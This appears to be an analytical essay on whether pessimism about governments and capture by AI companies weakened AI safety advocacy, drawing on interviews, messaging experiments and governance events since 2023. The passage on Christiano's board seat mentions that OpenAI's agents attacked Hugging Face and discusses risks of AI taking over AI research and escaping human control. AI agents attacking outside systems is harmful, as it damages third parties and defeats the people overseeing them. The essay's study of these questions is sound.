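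The distinction matters here because belief in capture is a form of institutional pessimism. Carpenter and Moss complain that people who allege capture often demand that the government abolish the agency, and that fatalism keeps them from looking for a cure. If a legislature scraps a weakly captured regulator because voters think all regulators are corrupt, the public loses protection that was still worth having, and the industry may welcome the change. Carpenter and Moss think companies now try to weaken rules more often than they try to use them against competitors, and an accusation of capture can help them weaken rules.

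Less drastic remedies include consulting experts who do not depend on the industry, appointing staff to argue against the agency's preferred decision, and letting outsiders review the agency's failures to act as well as its actions. All of these require somebody to believe that the agency is worth improving.

### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before any general-purpose AI regulation was in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union. They asked which channels of industry influence mattered most, and the table lists the six that came up most often.

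| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
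| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |

The interviewees mostly feared that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and one of these thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The accusation that Anthropic promotes safety to capture its regulators therefore concerns the kind of capture these experts worried about least. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations, because companies and investors make them when it suits their interests.

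Some of the experts interviewed worried that companies used their voluntary safety policies, and the commitments they made to the White House in 2023, to settle in advance what a law would require. One said that companies also selected examples of responsible behaviour to suggest that officials had less need to intervene. These accounts are the best evidence that companies try to produce complacency, although they do not show that companies succeed.

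Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues agree that it was too early to say so, because they count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so what served the public interest was itself in dispute. Influence can also be hard to tell apart from expertise. A former congressional staffer said that giving congressional offices more technical knowledge made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. If a company paid for the adviser who provided that knowledge, this could be capture, or the adviser could have explained why a bill would not work.

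In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and to get around existing laws. The arguments that most often accompanied the instances were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a free hand for AI companies. Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat the situation as an emergency.

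Their count shows how varied the tactics are, but they say it does not measure how much capture occurs. Their categories are also much broader than those of Wei and colleagues. A company that interprets copyright law to suit itself may be doing something wrong without having any influence over a regulator, and a company that claims regulation stifles innovation may fail to convince anyone. Carpenter and Moss would want to know which decisions officials would have made differently without the pressure.

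### Fear of criticising the companies

Richard Ngo makes a different charge, that AI companies captured the people who were supposed to warn the public about them. These people had credibility, but they were not regulators and seldom had formal power over the companies. In Ngo's account, the companies gained the use of that credibility.

*What just happened?* argues that this happened mainly through fear. Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021, partly for the prestige and partly to influence the future of AI. He says he often acted there out of fear of antagonising executives, and made excuses for behaviour that contradicted the company's stated goals. Before joining, he had strongly downvoted a forum post that criticised the field's silence about AI companies, apparently because he feared it would alienate OpenAI. He was horrified to discover this when he reread the post. Ngo also recalls that when OpenAI's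 board tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023, several senior safety researchers pushed hard to bring him back because they were afraid of losing their influence.

Ngo thinks the safety arguments for building stronger models could excuse almost anything. A healthy field would catch the bad arguments through public criticism, but he thinks safety researchers were too charitable and too afraid of powerful people to offer it. He sees the result as pessimization, in which the field works against its own goals.

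Ngo also thinks the fear now holds back policy work. He says people in the field do not feel able to seek a ban on AI that rapidly improves itself, partly because they are too entangled with the companies and scared of offending them. He has no strong view on whether such a ban would be wise.

Ngo was there and admits his own part in what happened, which makes his testimony more credible than an outsider's suspicion. But much of it consists of inferences about other people's motives, and public silence is ambiguous. For example, Ngo can find no criticism of OpenAI that Paul Christiano published during his years there, though he understands that Christiano internally opposed the push for larger models. Ngo answers that outsiders could not see this opposition and took the presence of a respected researcher as evidence that OpenAI's strategy was sound.

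A commenter from the same community thought Ngo had underestimated how hard his advice is to follow. In early 2023, the commenter's research group noticed several easy ways to make language models more capable and chose not to publish them. The group got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The commenter also noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Ngo's models of integrity, became influential because he had worked at OpenAI before leaving in protest. Someone with even better judgement might never have joined, and few people would have heard of them. If this is right, the field rewards people for joining AI companies first, and appeals to courage will change little until somebody also rewards those who never join.

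### A seat on OpenAI's board

Ngo's complaint became a public dispute on 9 September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes as having authority over the company's safety practices. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

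Ngo responded by giving up his membership of Constellation, a shared office used by many safety organisations, including METR and the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. He wrote that Christiano was the closest these organisations had to a leader, and that someone whose judgement so many people rely on should not take a position that biases what he can say. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before. Ngo expected the appointment mainly to help OpenAI deflect criticism, unless Christiano committed to speaking openly and showed he was willing to be fired for it.

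Christiano is not complacent about AI in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). He thinks that AI could soon take over AI research and improve so quickly that people permanently lose control of it, and that most people could then die. He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warns that these are rough personal estimates. He does not think that the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

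He also believes reaching an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries. But he thinks the leading developers can do a lot alone in the meantime. They can improve their safeguards, slow down where necessary, share evidence about the danger and work towards common standards, which would also make a wider agreement easier. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it did what the situation requires. He says joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, and asks people to judge all developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

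The best argument for taking the seat is that it carries legal power that a company researcher lacks. Under OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general of California, as quoted by a commenter on Christiano's statement, the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow a release. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before making any material change to this authority. The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. If the danger is as close as Christiano thinks, someone who understands it may do more good with those powers this year than by campaigning for a law that takes three years to pass.

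Another commenter defended a division of labour in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and give up some freedom to speak publicly, while others stay independent and speak freely. Christiano does seem to have given up some of that freedom, since he acknowledges softening his public writing because he is a director.

The powers have limits. Halting a release does not stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, and one commenter thought most of the extinction risk lay there. Nine people, including Altman, sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's, so the nonprofit's board is largely overseeing its own members. In 2023 an earlier board used its formal power to dismiss Altman and had to take him back within days.

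Commenters also asked whether Christiano would speak out if the committee failed. When he left OpenAI in 2021, he signed its standard agreement not to criticise the company, and he had not mentioned this publicly. He answered in detail and said he holds no equity in OpenAI. The commenter who had first called his new role defensible found the reply reasonable.

Whether Christiano's seat on the board reduces risk depends on whether he can do more good as a director than he does harm by weakening outside pressure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI accounts for one of the four percentage points of risk over the next year, and that a capable director could cut its share by a tenth. That would lower the total by 0.1 points, or one chance in a thousand, which is an enormous benefit if most of humanity might die. Now suppose that outside pressure could cut the total by 0.5 points, but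 loses a fifth of its effect because Christiano's presence on the board makes the public less worried. That loss is also 0.1 points, which cancels the benefit of the seat. If the pressure loses only a fiftieth of its effect, taking the seat was clearly right. Ngo and Christiano disagree partly about figures like these, and neither has a way to measure them.

### Hope or resignation?

If insiders stayed close to the companies because they trusted them, then optimism contributed to their capture. But they may have joined the companies because they had lost hope that anyone outside would stop AI, and a company seemed the only place where they could make a difference. In that case, pessimism about governments helped weaken the people who might have pressed governments to act, and capture is evidence that pessimism causes failure.

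A researcher can also be both pessimistic and optimistic, since losing hope in Congress gives them more reason to want to believe in Sam Altman.

There is evidence of resignation. Karen Hao argues in her history of OpenAI, which Ngo quotes, that the company repeatedly justified its behaviour by treating AGI as inevitable and concluding that it had to build ever stronger models to prepare itself and society. The researchers who expected someone else to launch a chatbot if they did not reasoned similarly. A person who thinks that no government or agreement will stop the technology has little left to do except influence how a company builds it.

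Trust in particular people mattered too. Ngo remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would be good for safety because it would avoid an "overhang", a large stock of computing power that a later breakthrough could suddenly put to use. Ngo took this at face value until he learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would greatly increase the supply of computing power. His mistake was to believe a company's leader, and a higher opinion of governments might not have prevented it.

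Many insiders may have had no settled view of institutions. Ngo says that money, prestige and closeness to power attract people in his field, including him. The commenter who defended people who find his advice too demanding argued that people rarely decide to do harm for a large salary; instead, their beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful.

Cause and effect can also run the other way, with capture producing pessimism. An employee who would lose a fortune by leaving has a strong incentive to conclude that regulation is hopeless and that their own work is the best anyone can do. That pessimism then helps keep them in the job. A survey that found despair about governments among company staff would not show whether the despair came before the job or after it.

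Insiders' choices once governments offered an alternative are more informative. Geoffrey Irving left the companies for the UK's AI Safety Institute. He wrote that the arguments for doing safety work inside companies were often correct, but that he had found them "uneasy to live in day to day". His move suggests that some people had stayed at the companies partly because they had nowhere else to go. Christiano's time in government is weaker evidence, because he had left OpenAI in 2021, before these institutes existed. Many other safety researchers stayed at the companies, so the lack of a government job can't explain why all of them had stayed.

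Christiano's return to OpenAI does not fit either explanation well. He has worked for the government under two administrations and still wants domestic and international coordination, so he has not given up on outside regulation. He is also plainly worried about the industry. He seems to have returned because he thinks the danger may arrive before the coordination does, so he seems more pessimistic about how fast institutions can act than about how well.

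Pessimism about governments therefore probably explains some of the capture Ngo describes, but trust in company leaders and ordinary ambition explain some of it too, and nobody has established how much each contributes. It would help to separate these causes if people did as Ngo suggests and stated publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, then said so when events proved those beliefs wrong or their reasons changed. A researcher who stays at an AI company only because they believe governments will not act could name the law or treaty that would persuade them to leave. If governments then adopted it and the researcher stayed anyway, pessimism would not have been the reason.

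## What do experiments on corruption, climate and protest show?

Advocates' own accounts can't show how pessimism affected them, because nobody knows how they would have acted with higher hopes. An experiment can give a better answer by sending a discouraging message to randomly chosen people and comparing them with the rest. Few such experiments have been done on AI strategists, so the closest evidence comes from members of the public deciding whether to pay a bribe, plant a tree or join a protest.

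### Bribing the police in Costa Rica

Bribery resembles a trust dilemma. A driver who offers money to an honest police officer risks a charge of attempted bribery as well as a ticket, and an officer who hints at a bribe risks a complaint. Each is more willing to try if they think the other is probably corrupt. *Corruption as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Corbacho, Gingerich and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game with two stable outcomes, one in which all drivers and officers are willing to deal corruptly and one in which none are. Harsher penalties make the honest outcome more likely, but a country with strict laws can still reach the corrupt outcome if its people are cynical enough.

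To test whether beliefs have this effect, interviewers visited 4,200 adults in the urban region around San José, Costa Rica's capital, in 2013 and 2014. About a third saw a flyer reporting that the share of Costa Ricans who had witnessed corruption had risen from 16% to 24% in five years. Another third saw a flyer reporting that the courts had received 6,812 cases of assault with a deadly weapon in a year but sent only 47 people to prison for it. The rest saw no flyer. Later in the interview, interviewers asked everyone whether they would bribe a police officer to avoid a traffic ticket.

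People often lie about whether they would pay a bribe, so the interviewers asked in a way that hid each person's answer. They read out two statements, "my mother was born in October, November or December" and one about being willing to pay the bribe. People answered "A" if both statements were true or both were false, and "B" if only one was true. About 26.4% of mothers were born in those months, so 73.6% of people should answer "A" if nobody would pay a bribe, and only 26.4% should if everybody would. If 64% answer "A", about 20% of the people asked would pay. At the end of the interview, the interviewers also asked people directly whether they would pay, and Corbacho and colleagues combined the two sets of answers.

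An estimated 27% of those who saw no flyer would pay a bribe, compared with 35% of those who saw the flyer about rising corruption. The difference of eight percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 15 points. A more restrictive statistical model puts the difference at four or five points. Using the direct answers alone, it is only three points, perhaps because people were embarrassed to admit they would pay.

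This is fairly good evidence that a bleak belief about other people can make someone behave worse, though the answers are about an imagined traffic stop. Corbacho and colleagues report that 76% of people remembered the flyer, but not how much it changed their estimate of corruption. That makes it hard to tell whether the feedback is strong enough to keep a country corrupt or would fade, as it did in the earlier arithmetic about treaties. The researchers also expect weaker results in countries with a long-settled reputation for honesty or corruption, where one flyer would change few minds.

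The flyer about the courts is closer to institutional pessimism, and it had no statistically detectable effect: about 24% of those who saw it would pay a bribe, compared with 27% of those who saw no flyer. People responded to news about their fellow citizens but not to news that the state was failing. This was not a strong test, since a driver can learn little about the traffic police from the courts' record on assault.

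### A bribery game in Lagos

Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021), in *The Curse of Good Intentions*, studied what people did when real money was at stake. They recruited a representative sample of households in Lagos, Nigeria, and 1,200 people played a game on a tablet. Each player was told that they and a stranger elsewhere in the city had $5 each. The player could pay a third party a $1.50 bribe to get the stranger's $5, leaving the player with $8.50 and the stranger with nothing. These were meaningful sums, since the minimum wage was about $2.10 a day. Players learned only afterwards that the stranger did not exist.

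Before the game, each of five groups of about 200 players heard a different one-paragraph message of the kind anti-corruption campaigns use. A sixth group heard nothing, and 41% of that group paid the bribe. The table shows how much each message changed the probability of paying, in percentage points. The last column covers the 57% of people who already thought corruption was pervasive, whom Cheeseman and Peiffer call "pessimistic perceivers".

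| Message | All players | Pessimistic perceivers |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption is widespread | +13 | +18 |
| Religious leaders condemn corruption | +10 | +20 |
| The state government is reducing corruption | +8 (not significant) | +13 |
| Corruption hurts local communities, which should fight it | +3 (not significant) | +8 (not significant) |
| Corruption steals your taxes | −1 (not significant) | +11 |

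None of the messages, even the good news about the government, reduced bribery overall, and two increased it. According to U4's *Message misunderstood*, a review of such campaigns, four of the five messages also made people less likely to agree that taxes should be paid. However, the message about taxes reduced bribery by about 15 points among the less pessimistic players.

The mechanism must differ from the one in the Costa Rican model. In Lagos the bribe always worked, so other people's honesty didn't affect what it earned. The messages also didn't change how common people thought corruption was. They seem to have reminded people of what they already believed, which perhaps made bribery feel normal. If so, repeating a bleak view in a community that already holds it could still affect what people do.

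*Replicating Backfire Effects in Anti-Corruption Messaging* (Bergeron-Boutin, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data. The average effects in the table's middle column hardly changed under other statistical methods, though the result for religious leaders is close to the usual cut-off for significance. But with 200 players per group, the original experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 14 points or more, and studies this small tend to overestimate the effects they find.

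The results for pessimists are less secure. Almost everybody in the sample thought corruption was common, so the cutoff between the two groups was rather arbitrary. Respondents could count as less pessimistic even if they said that corruption among officials was "very common", that it was "very widespread" in Nigeria and that most people they knew had paid a bribe. More than a fifth of the less pessimistic group scored that high. When Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues moved the cutoff, the results for pessimists became unstable. Only the message about taxes clearly affected the two groups differently. The questions that measured pessimism also came after the messages, which could have biased the comparison.

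An earlier survey by Peiffer in Jakarta, summarised by Cheeseman and Peiffer, is closer to advocates' situation because it asked about joining a campaign. All four messages read to a sample of 1,000 people made them less confident that ordinary people could easily take part in fighting corruption, and less willing to join an anti-corruption organisation or a protest. The survey measured stated intentions, but the results are what one would expect if talk of an intractable problem keeps people from working on it.

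Some messages avoid this kind of damage. In Port Moresby, the capital of Papua New Guinea, Peiffer and a colleague found that presenting corruption as a local problem improved people's attitudes towards reporting it. *Unraveling the Paradox of Anticorruption Messaging*, an experiment based on the reform of a tax administration, confirmed that ordinary campaign messages can backfire. But the alternative it tested lowered perceived corruption and people's readiness to evade tax, especially among sceptics. News of a working institution may help when people believe it, although the message about the government's success in Lagos did not help.

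### Does good news about the climate make people relax?

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether to frighten people or encourage them, and *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025) describes the dispute as still active. Some researchers warn that frightening messages make the problem look insurmountable and leave people feeling helpless, while others worry that reassuring messages make people complacent.

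Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, made use of the rare good news that global carbon emissions had not grown in 2014. They gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral account of progress in cutting emissions. Compared with the pessimistic account, the optimistic one made people feel less at risk and less distressed, and therefore less motivated to help. It did not make them feel more capable of solving the problem, although supporters of hopeful messages had predicted that it would.

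This suggests that good news can cause complacency, but the experiment was fairly small. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 144 people, and a comparison between two such groups can reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more. The experiment also measured motivation, which often does not lead to action.

A fundraising test described in Harvard Gazette's *The negative side of positive thinking* (2017) did measure action. The behavioural scientist Todd Rogers and colleagues compared two emails to a Democratic candidate's supporters, one saying the candidate was narrowly ahead and the other saying he was behind. The second email drew more clicks and donations. Because a candidate who is slightly behind can still win, this supports the earlier suggestion that people work hardest when the outcome seems undecided. It does not show how supporters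 would respond if told the candidate was certain to lose.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The test compared 11 approaches that experts had proposed, such as writing a letter to someone in a future generation or reading material meant to provoke negative emotions. A control group read a literary passage. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs, their support for climate policies and whether they would share a climate fact on social media.

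They could also do a tedious task to help the climate. On each page, they had to search for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page they finished, up to eight.

The negative material raised willingness to share the climate fact by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But it also appeared to reduce tree planting, which none of the 11 approaches increased. The negative material therefore seems to have encouraged people to share information, which is easy, without getting them to make more effort.

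The fall in planting may have had little to do with gloom, though. The approaches that reduced planting included the letter to a future generation and an invitation to work together, neither of which is gloomy. They were also the approaches that took longest, so people may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each approach took, some of the negative effects remained, but five other approaches now seemed to increase planting.

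The effects also depended on the audience. The negative material reduced support for climate policies among people who had doubts about climate change, but not among those who were already convinced, who are more like safety advocates. Emphasising what people can achieve together increased policy support among people with moderate to high belief in climate change.

In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans and measured their effects on political action, including writing a letter that the researchers delivered to the person's representative. The most consistently effective approach increased advocacy by up to ten percentage points. It described successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's part in advancing climate policy, and told people that taking part would make them happier and help them make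 friends. Because the approach combined these two messages, the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from the belief that campaigning works.

This result is compatible with Hornsey and Fielding's. Their readers learned that emissions had stopped growing, which they might have taken to mean that the problem was solving itself. The message about the Sunrise Movement was that campaigners had made a difference, which gives readers a reason to join in. Similarly, an advocate may relax on hearing that governments are starting to deal with AI, but on hearing that a dozen people with a draft bill changed the minister's mind, they may start drafting a bill of their own.

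Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey that separated "constructive doubt", such as the belief that most people are unwilling to act, from "fatalistic doubt", such as the belief that humans cannot affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature". People with more constructive doubt were more likely to say they would contact officials, sign petitions and support climate policies, while those with more fatalistic doubt were less likely to.

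Pessimism about institutions looks more like constructive doubt, since it is a low opinion of what other people will do rather than a belief that nothing could work. But the survey shows only that the attitudes are correlated. Campaigning for climate policy could itself produce the doubt, because campaigners meet many people who refuse to help.

### Belief in a group's power

Psychologists who study protest use the term "group efficacy" for the belief that a group can achieve its aims by acting together. In 2008 Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.34 between group efficacy and collective action, which included both intentions and actual participation. Differences in efficacy so measured account for about 12% of the differences in action. A sense of injustice and identification with the group correlated with action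 to a similar degree. A larger review by Maximilian Agostini and van Zomeren in 2021, covering more than 120,000 people, also found that people who believed in their group's power were more willing to act.

This fits the claim that pessimism keeps advocates out of politics, but the link is moderate. Many people with little hope protest anyway, because they are angry or their friends are going. Most of the studies measured belief and action at about the same time. Joining a successful march can make someone more confident in the group, so some of the correlation probably exists because action strengthens belief.

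Doubting that they can succeed may also change what kind of action people support. In 2011, Nicole Tausch and colleagues published three surveys, of 332 German students opposed to tuition fees, 156 Indian Muslims asked about their group's disadvantages and 466 British Muslims asked about British foreign policy. People who thought their group could succeed were more willing to join accepted forms of protest, such as demonstrations. Those who thought their group had little power tended to be more supportive of actions that most of society condemns, including violence. Tausch and colleagues suggest that people who expect ordinary politics to fail may feel they have nothing to lose.

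The parallel in AI safety is unilateral plans, which appeal most to people who have given up on governments. If despair about lawful cooperation makes drastic action more attractive, pessimism could do harm even among people who keep working. But the surveys measured attitudes at only one time, and people who felt contempt for their opponents were also more likely to support radical action. Contempt for the authorities may lead someone to expect nothing from them and to want to hurt them, without one causing the other.

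Whether pessimism about institutions leads someone to violence probably depends on how they think its chances compare with those of peaceful methods. Yudkowsky has very low expectations of ordinary politics, yet argues against unlawful force because he thinks it would fail too. Someone who gives peaceful methods a 2% chance of success and violence no chance has no strategic reason to turn to violence. The danger comes from people who are pessimistic about institutions and overconfident about what they could do alone.

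### Cynicism, public spirit and the demand for rules

The political scientist Steven Kelman made an early version of the argument that cynicism about politics can be self-fulfilling in his 1987 essay *"Public Choice" and Public Spirit*. He was criticizing public choice theory, which explains politics by assuming that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests, as buyers and sellers do in a market. Kelman thought this was a poor description of government, where many people try to do what is right for the country. He also thought it was dangerous. He argued that people behave unselfishly in politics partly because society expects them to, and that a theory that treats selfishness as normal weakens this expectation, so cynics could help create the selfish politics they describe.

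The results from Lagos are consistent with Kelman's mechanism, which he argued for but did not test in an experiment. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested a related idea in 1993 by having American students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. Economics students, whose courses often assume that people are self-interested, defected about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for other students. Some of this difference may have existed before they studied economics, since selfish people may be more likely to choose the subject.

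If Kelman is right, an official who keeps hearing that governments never act on long-term dangers may stop feeling obliged to try. By the same argument, claims that AI companies will always choose profit over safety could make that choice easier to excuse. But a low opinion of people in power can also be a reason to restrain them.

*Regulation and Distrust* (2010), by Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer, found that countries where people trust each other less have more regulation. It also found that people in low-trust countries want more regulation, even when they know their government is corrupt.

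Their model explains why this can be reasonable. In it, some businesses will pollute or cheat their customers if nobody stops them. Voters see little need for rules when most people behave responsibly, but when many do not, voters prefer rules enforced by corrupt officials to no rules, because even a bribable inspector limits the damage somewhat. Regulation then gives people less reason to become trustworthy, so distrust and heavy regulation sustain each other.

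This is a problem for the simple claim that distrust weakens government. Someone who distrusts AI companies may demand strict laws while thinking poorly of the people who would enforce them. Fear that the industry will capture its regulator need not weaken that demand either, since a partly captured regulator can still be better than none.

The finding gives only limited comfort. It comes mainly from comparisons between countries, which may differ in many other ways, and it largely concerns distrust of other people and of business. In the model, low-trust societies get many rules but also a lot of corruption. A pessimistic public might therefore get an AI law passed and still see its prediction of poor enforcement come true.

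### From the public to a few professionals

These experiments mostly measured how people responded to a few minutes of reading. Safety advocates have thought about their subject for years, so one more gloomy essay may hardly affect them. But Corbacho and colleagues expect information to have the most effect when beliefs are already changing, and many advocates changed their minds about governments after the release of ChatGPT, so they might have been easier to influence in 2023 than in 2018.

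Professionals also have different alternatives from the people in these studies. Someone in Jakarta who decides not to join an anti-corruption group probably does nothing about corruption, but an AI researcher who gives up on treaties can work on alignment, and may work just as hard. The climate and protest studies measure whether people act at all, so they provide little evidence about how people choose between two demanding careers. That choice probably depends more on how much good an advocate thinks each career would do than on whether a message leaves them hopeful.

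The size of the group also matters. If a discouraging message makes eight in a hundred people more willing to pay a bribe, it affects 80,000 drivers in a city with a million of them. The same shift among 60 policy advocates would change the plans of about five people. Losing five advocates might make little difference if they are average, but if they are the only ones who understand how to inspect a data centre, a government could lack the advice it needs. If advocates defer to one respected person, the effect of a message depends mainly on whether it persuades that person.

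Research on the public is more directly useful for predicting how outsiders will respond to advocates. A warning about AI that offers no remedy might lead people to share it but do nothing else, as the negative climate material seems to have done. ControlAI at least gives the lawmakers it briefs something to do, by asking them to sign a statement. But nobody can tell how much difference the request makes without a comparison group that hears the same warning but isn't asked to sign.

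The organisers of an AI safety course could run a direct experiment on future advocates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of people who finish the course apply for policy jobs. The organisers could randomly assign half the graduates to read accurate accounts of campaigns that changed a law, and the rest to read about something else, then record which jobs each person applied for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, they would need about 350 people in each group. That is more than ten times the estimated number of full-time AI governance advocates in the United States, so the experiment would have to recruit newcomers, for example through a large online course. It would still not show how the same accounts would affect people who have led the field for years.

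## Has AI governance since 2023 gone as the pessimists expected?

If governments and companies would have failed whatever safety advocates did, pessimism about them was accurate and not self-fulfilling. Comparing old predictions with later events can't settle whether they would have, because a forecast that came true may have helped to bring about the failure it predicted. The comparison can still show which forecasts were wrong and so cannot have been self-fulfilling.

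### What people predicted

In December 2022 Grace quoted the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected any attempt to slow AGI research through regulation to fail, because politicians, voters and businesses all like scientific research, which creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought the attempt would be "massively counterproductive", because AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies, weirdos or Luddites. Others had told Grace that it was practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone the public.

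Grace disagreed, and guessed in turn that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies that the danger was extremely serious would lead to a decent slowdown. Grace admitted to having little evidence for this.

A year earlier, MIRI had published a series of conversations about AI risk. In the discussion that followed, one participant tried to make the vague dispute about civilizational adequacy concrete. They asked whether the major AI organisations would realise that their work could end the world, whether they would have any process for handling that, whether the process would be sufficient, and whether government intervention would make extinction more or less likely. One respondent thought the companies clearly did have some process, and expected regulation to help on balance, mainly because it is hard for rules to do worse than no rules at all. But the respondent leaned towards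 expecting net harm if the question included a military race to AGI, and described this view as very unstable.

The table sets out a test for each prediction.

| Prediction | It fails if |
|---|---|
| Regulation will not slow AGI research | A law holds back advanced models and developers obey it |
| Campaigning for regulation will turn AI researchers against advocates | Many researchers support the campaign |
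| Nobody can convince AI professors or the public | Large numbers of them say they are worried |
| AI companies will have some process for handling the danger | Leading companies have none |
| Convincing about ten company leaders will slow AI down | The leaders are worried but carry on at full speed |
| Government intervention will do more good than harm | Governments' rules and military ambitions raise the risk overall |

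### Statements, summits and institutes

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, as Roussel and colleagues recount. No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed, launched xAI a few months later. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it. The companies' response to the letter supports low expectations of them, but the signatures on the May statement are evidence against the idea that experts could not be persuaded.

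Governments reacted within months. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In November, Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about catastrophic risks. This was more than most pessimists had expected, as MIRI acknowledged. But the declaration was not binding, and interest in catastrophic risks faded. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The hosts had replaced "safety" in the event's title with "action", and the Indian hosts of the 2026 summit chose "impact". The summits are evidence that governments will pay attention to AI safety, but also that their attention may not last long.

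Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and other countries followed. Roussel and colleagues present these as evidence that expert warnings produced rapid political action, but leave out the reversals that came next. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June his administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added the job of resisting foreign rules that burden American companies. The center still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its survival under a hostile administration is better than a pessimist would have predicted, but it lost part of its purpose, so its history supports neither side clearly.

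The British institute is a better example for optimists. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, to emphasise crime and national security, and has served three prime ministers from two parties. The latest Budget set aside another £500 million for a package that includes testing advanced AI and defending public services against cyberattacks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The institute has lasted and grown, though critics such as David Krueger doubt its methods.

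### Laws about disclosure

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious law so far. It came into force in August 2024, and since August 2025 developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. The Act gives some reason for optimism, since a large jurisdiction wrote binding rules for the technology that worries safety advocates most. The proposed delay suggests that rules may take effect later than planned, although it did not cover those on powerful models.

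In the United States, the states acted first. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, under which large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and leave employees free to warn about catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

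These laws disprove the strongest form of pessimism, that American politicians would never regulate for catastrophic risk. But the laws mainly require companies to describe what they are doing. A company that published a weak plan and followed it could comply with most of the requirements while building superintelligence as fast as it liked.

Congress has repeatedly considered overriding such state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the House-passed ten-year ban on state AI laws. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass a ban (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt failed too, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

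Later proposals have offered something in exchange for overriding state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override them for three years. It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

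By September, Senate negotiators wanted to go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state laws. By then, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

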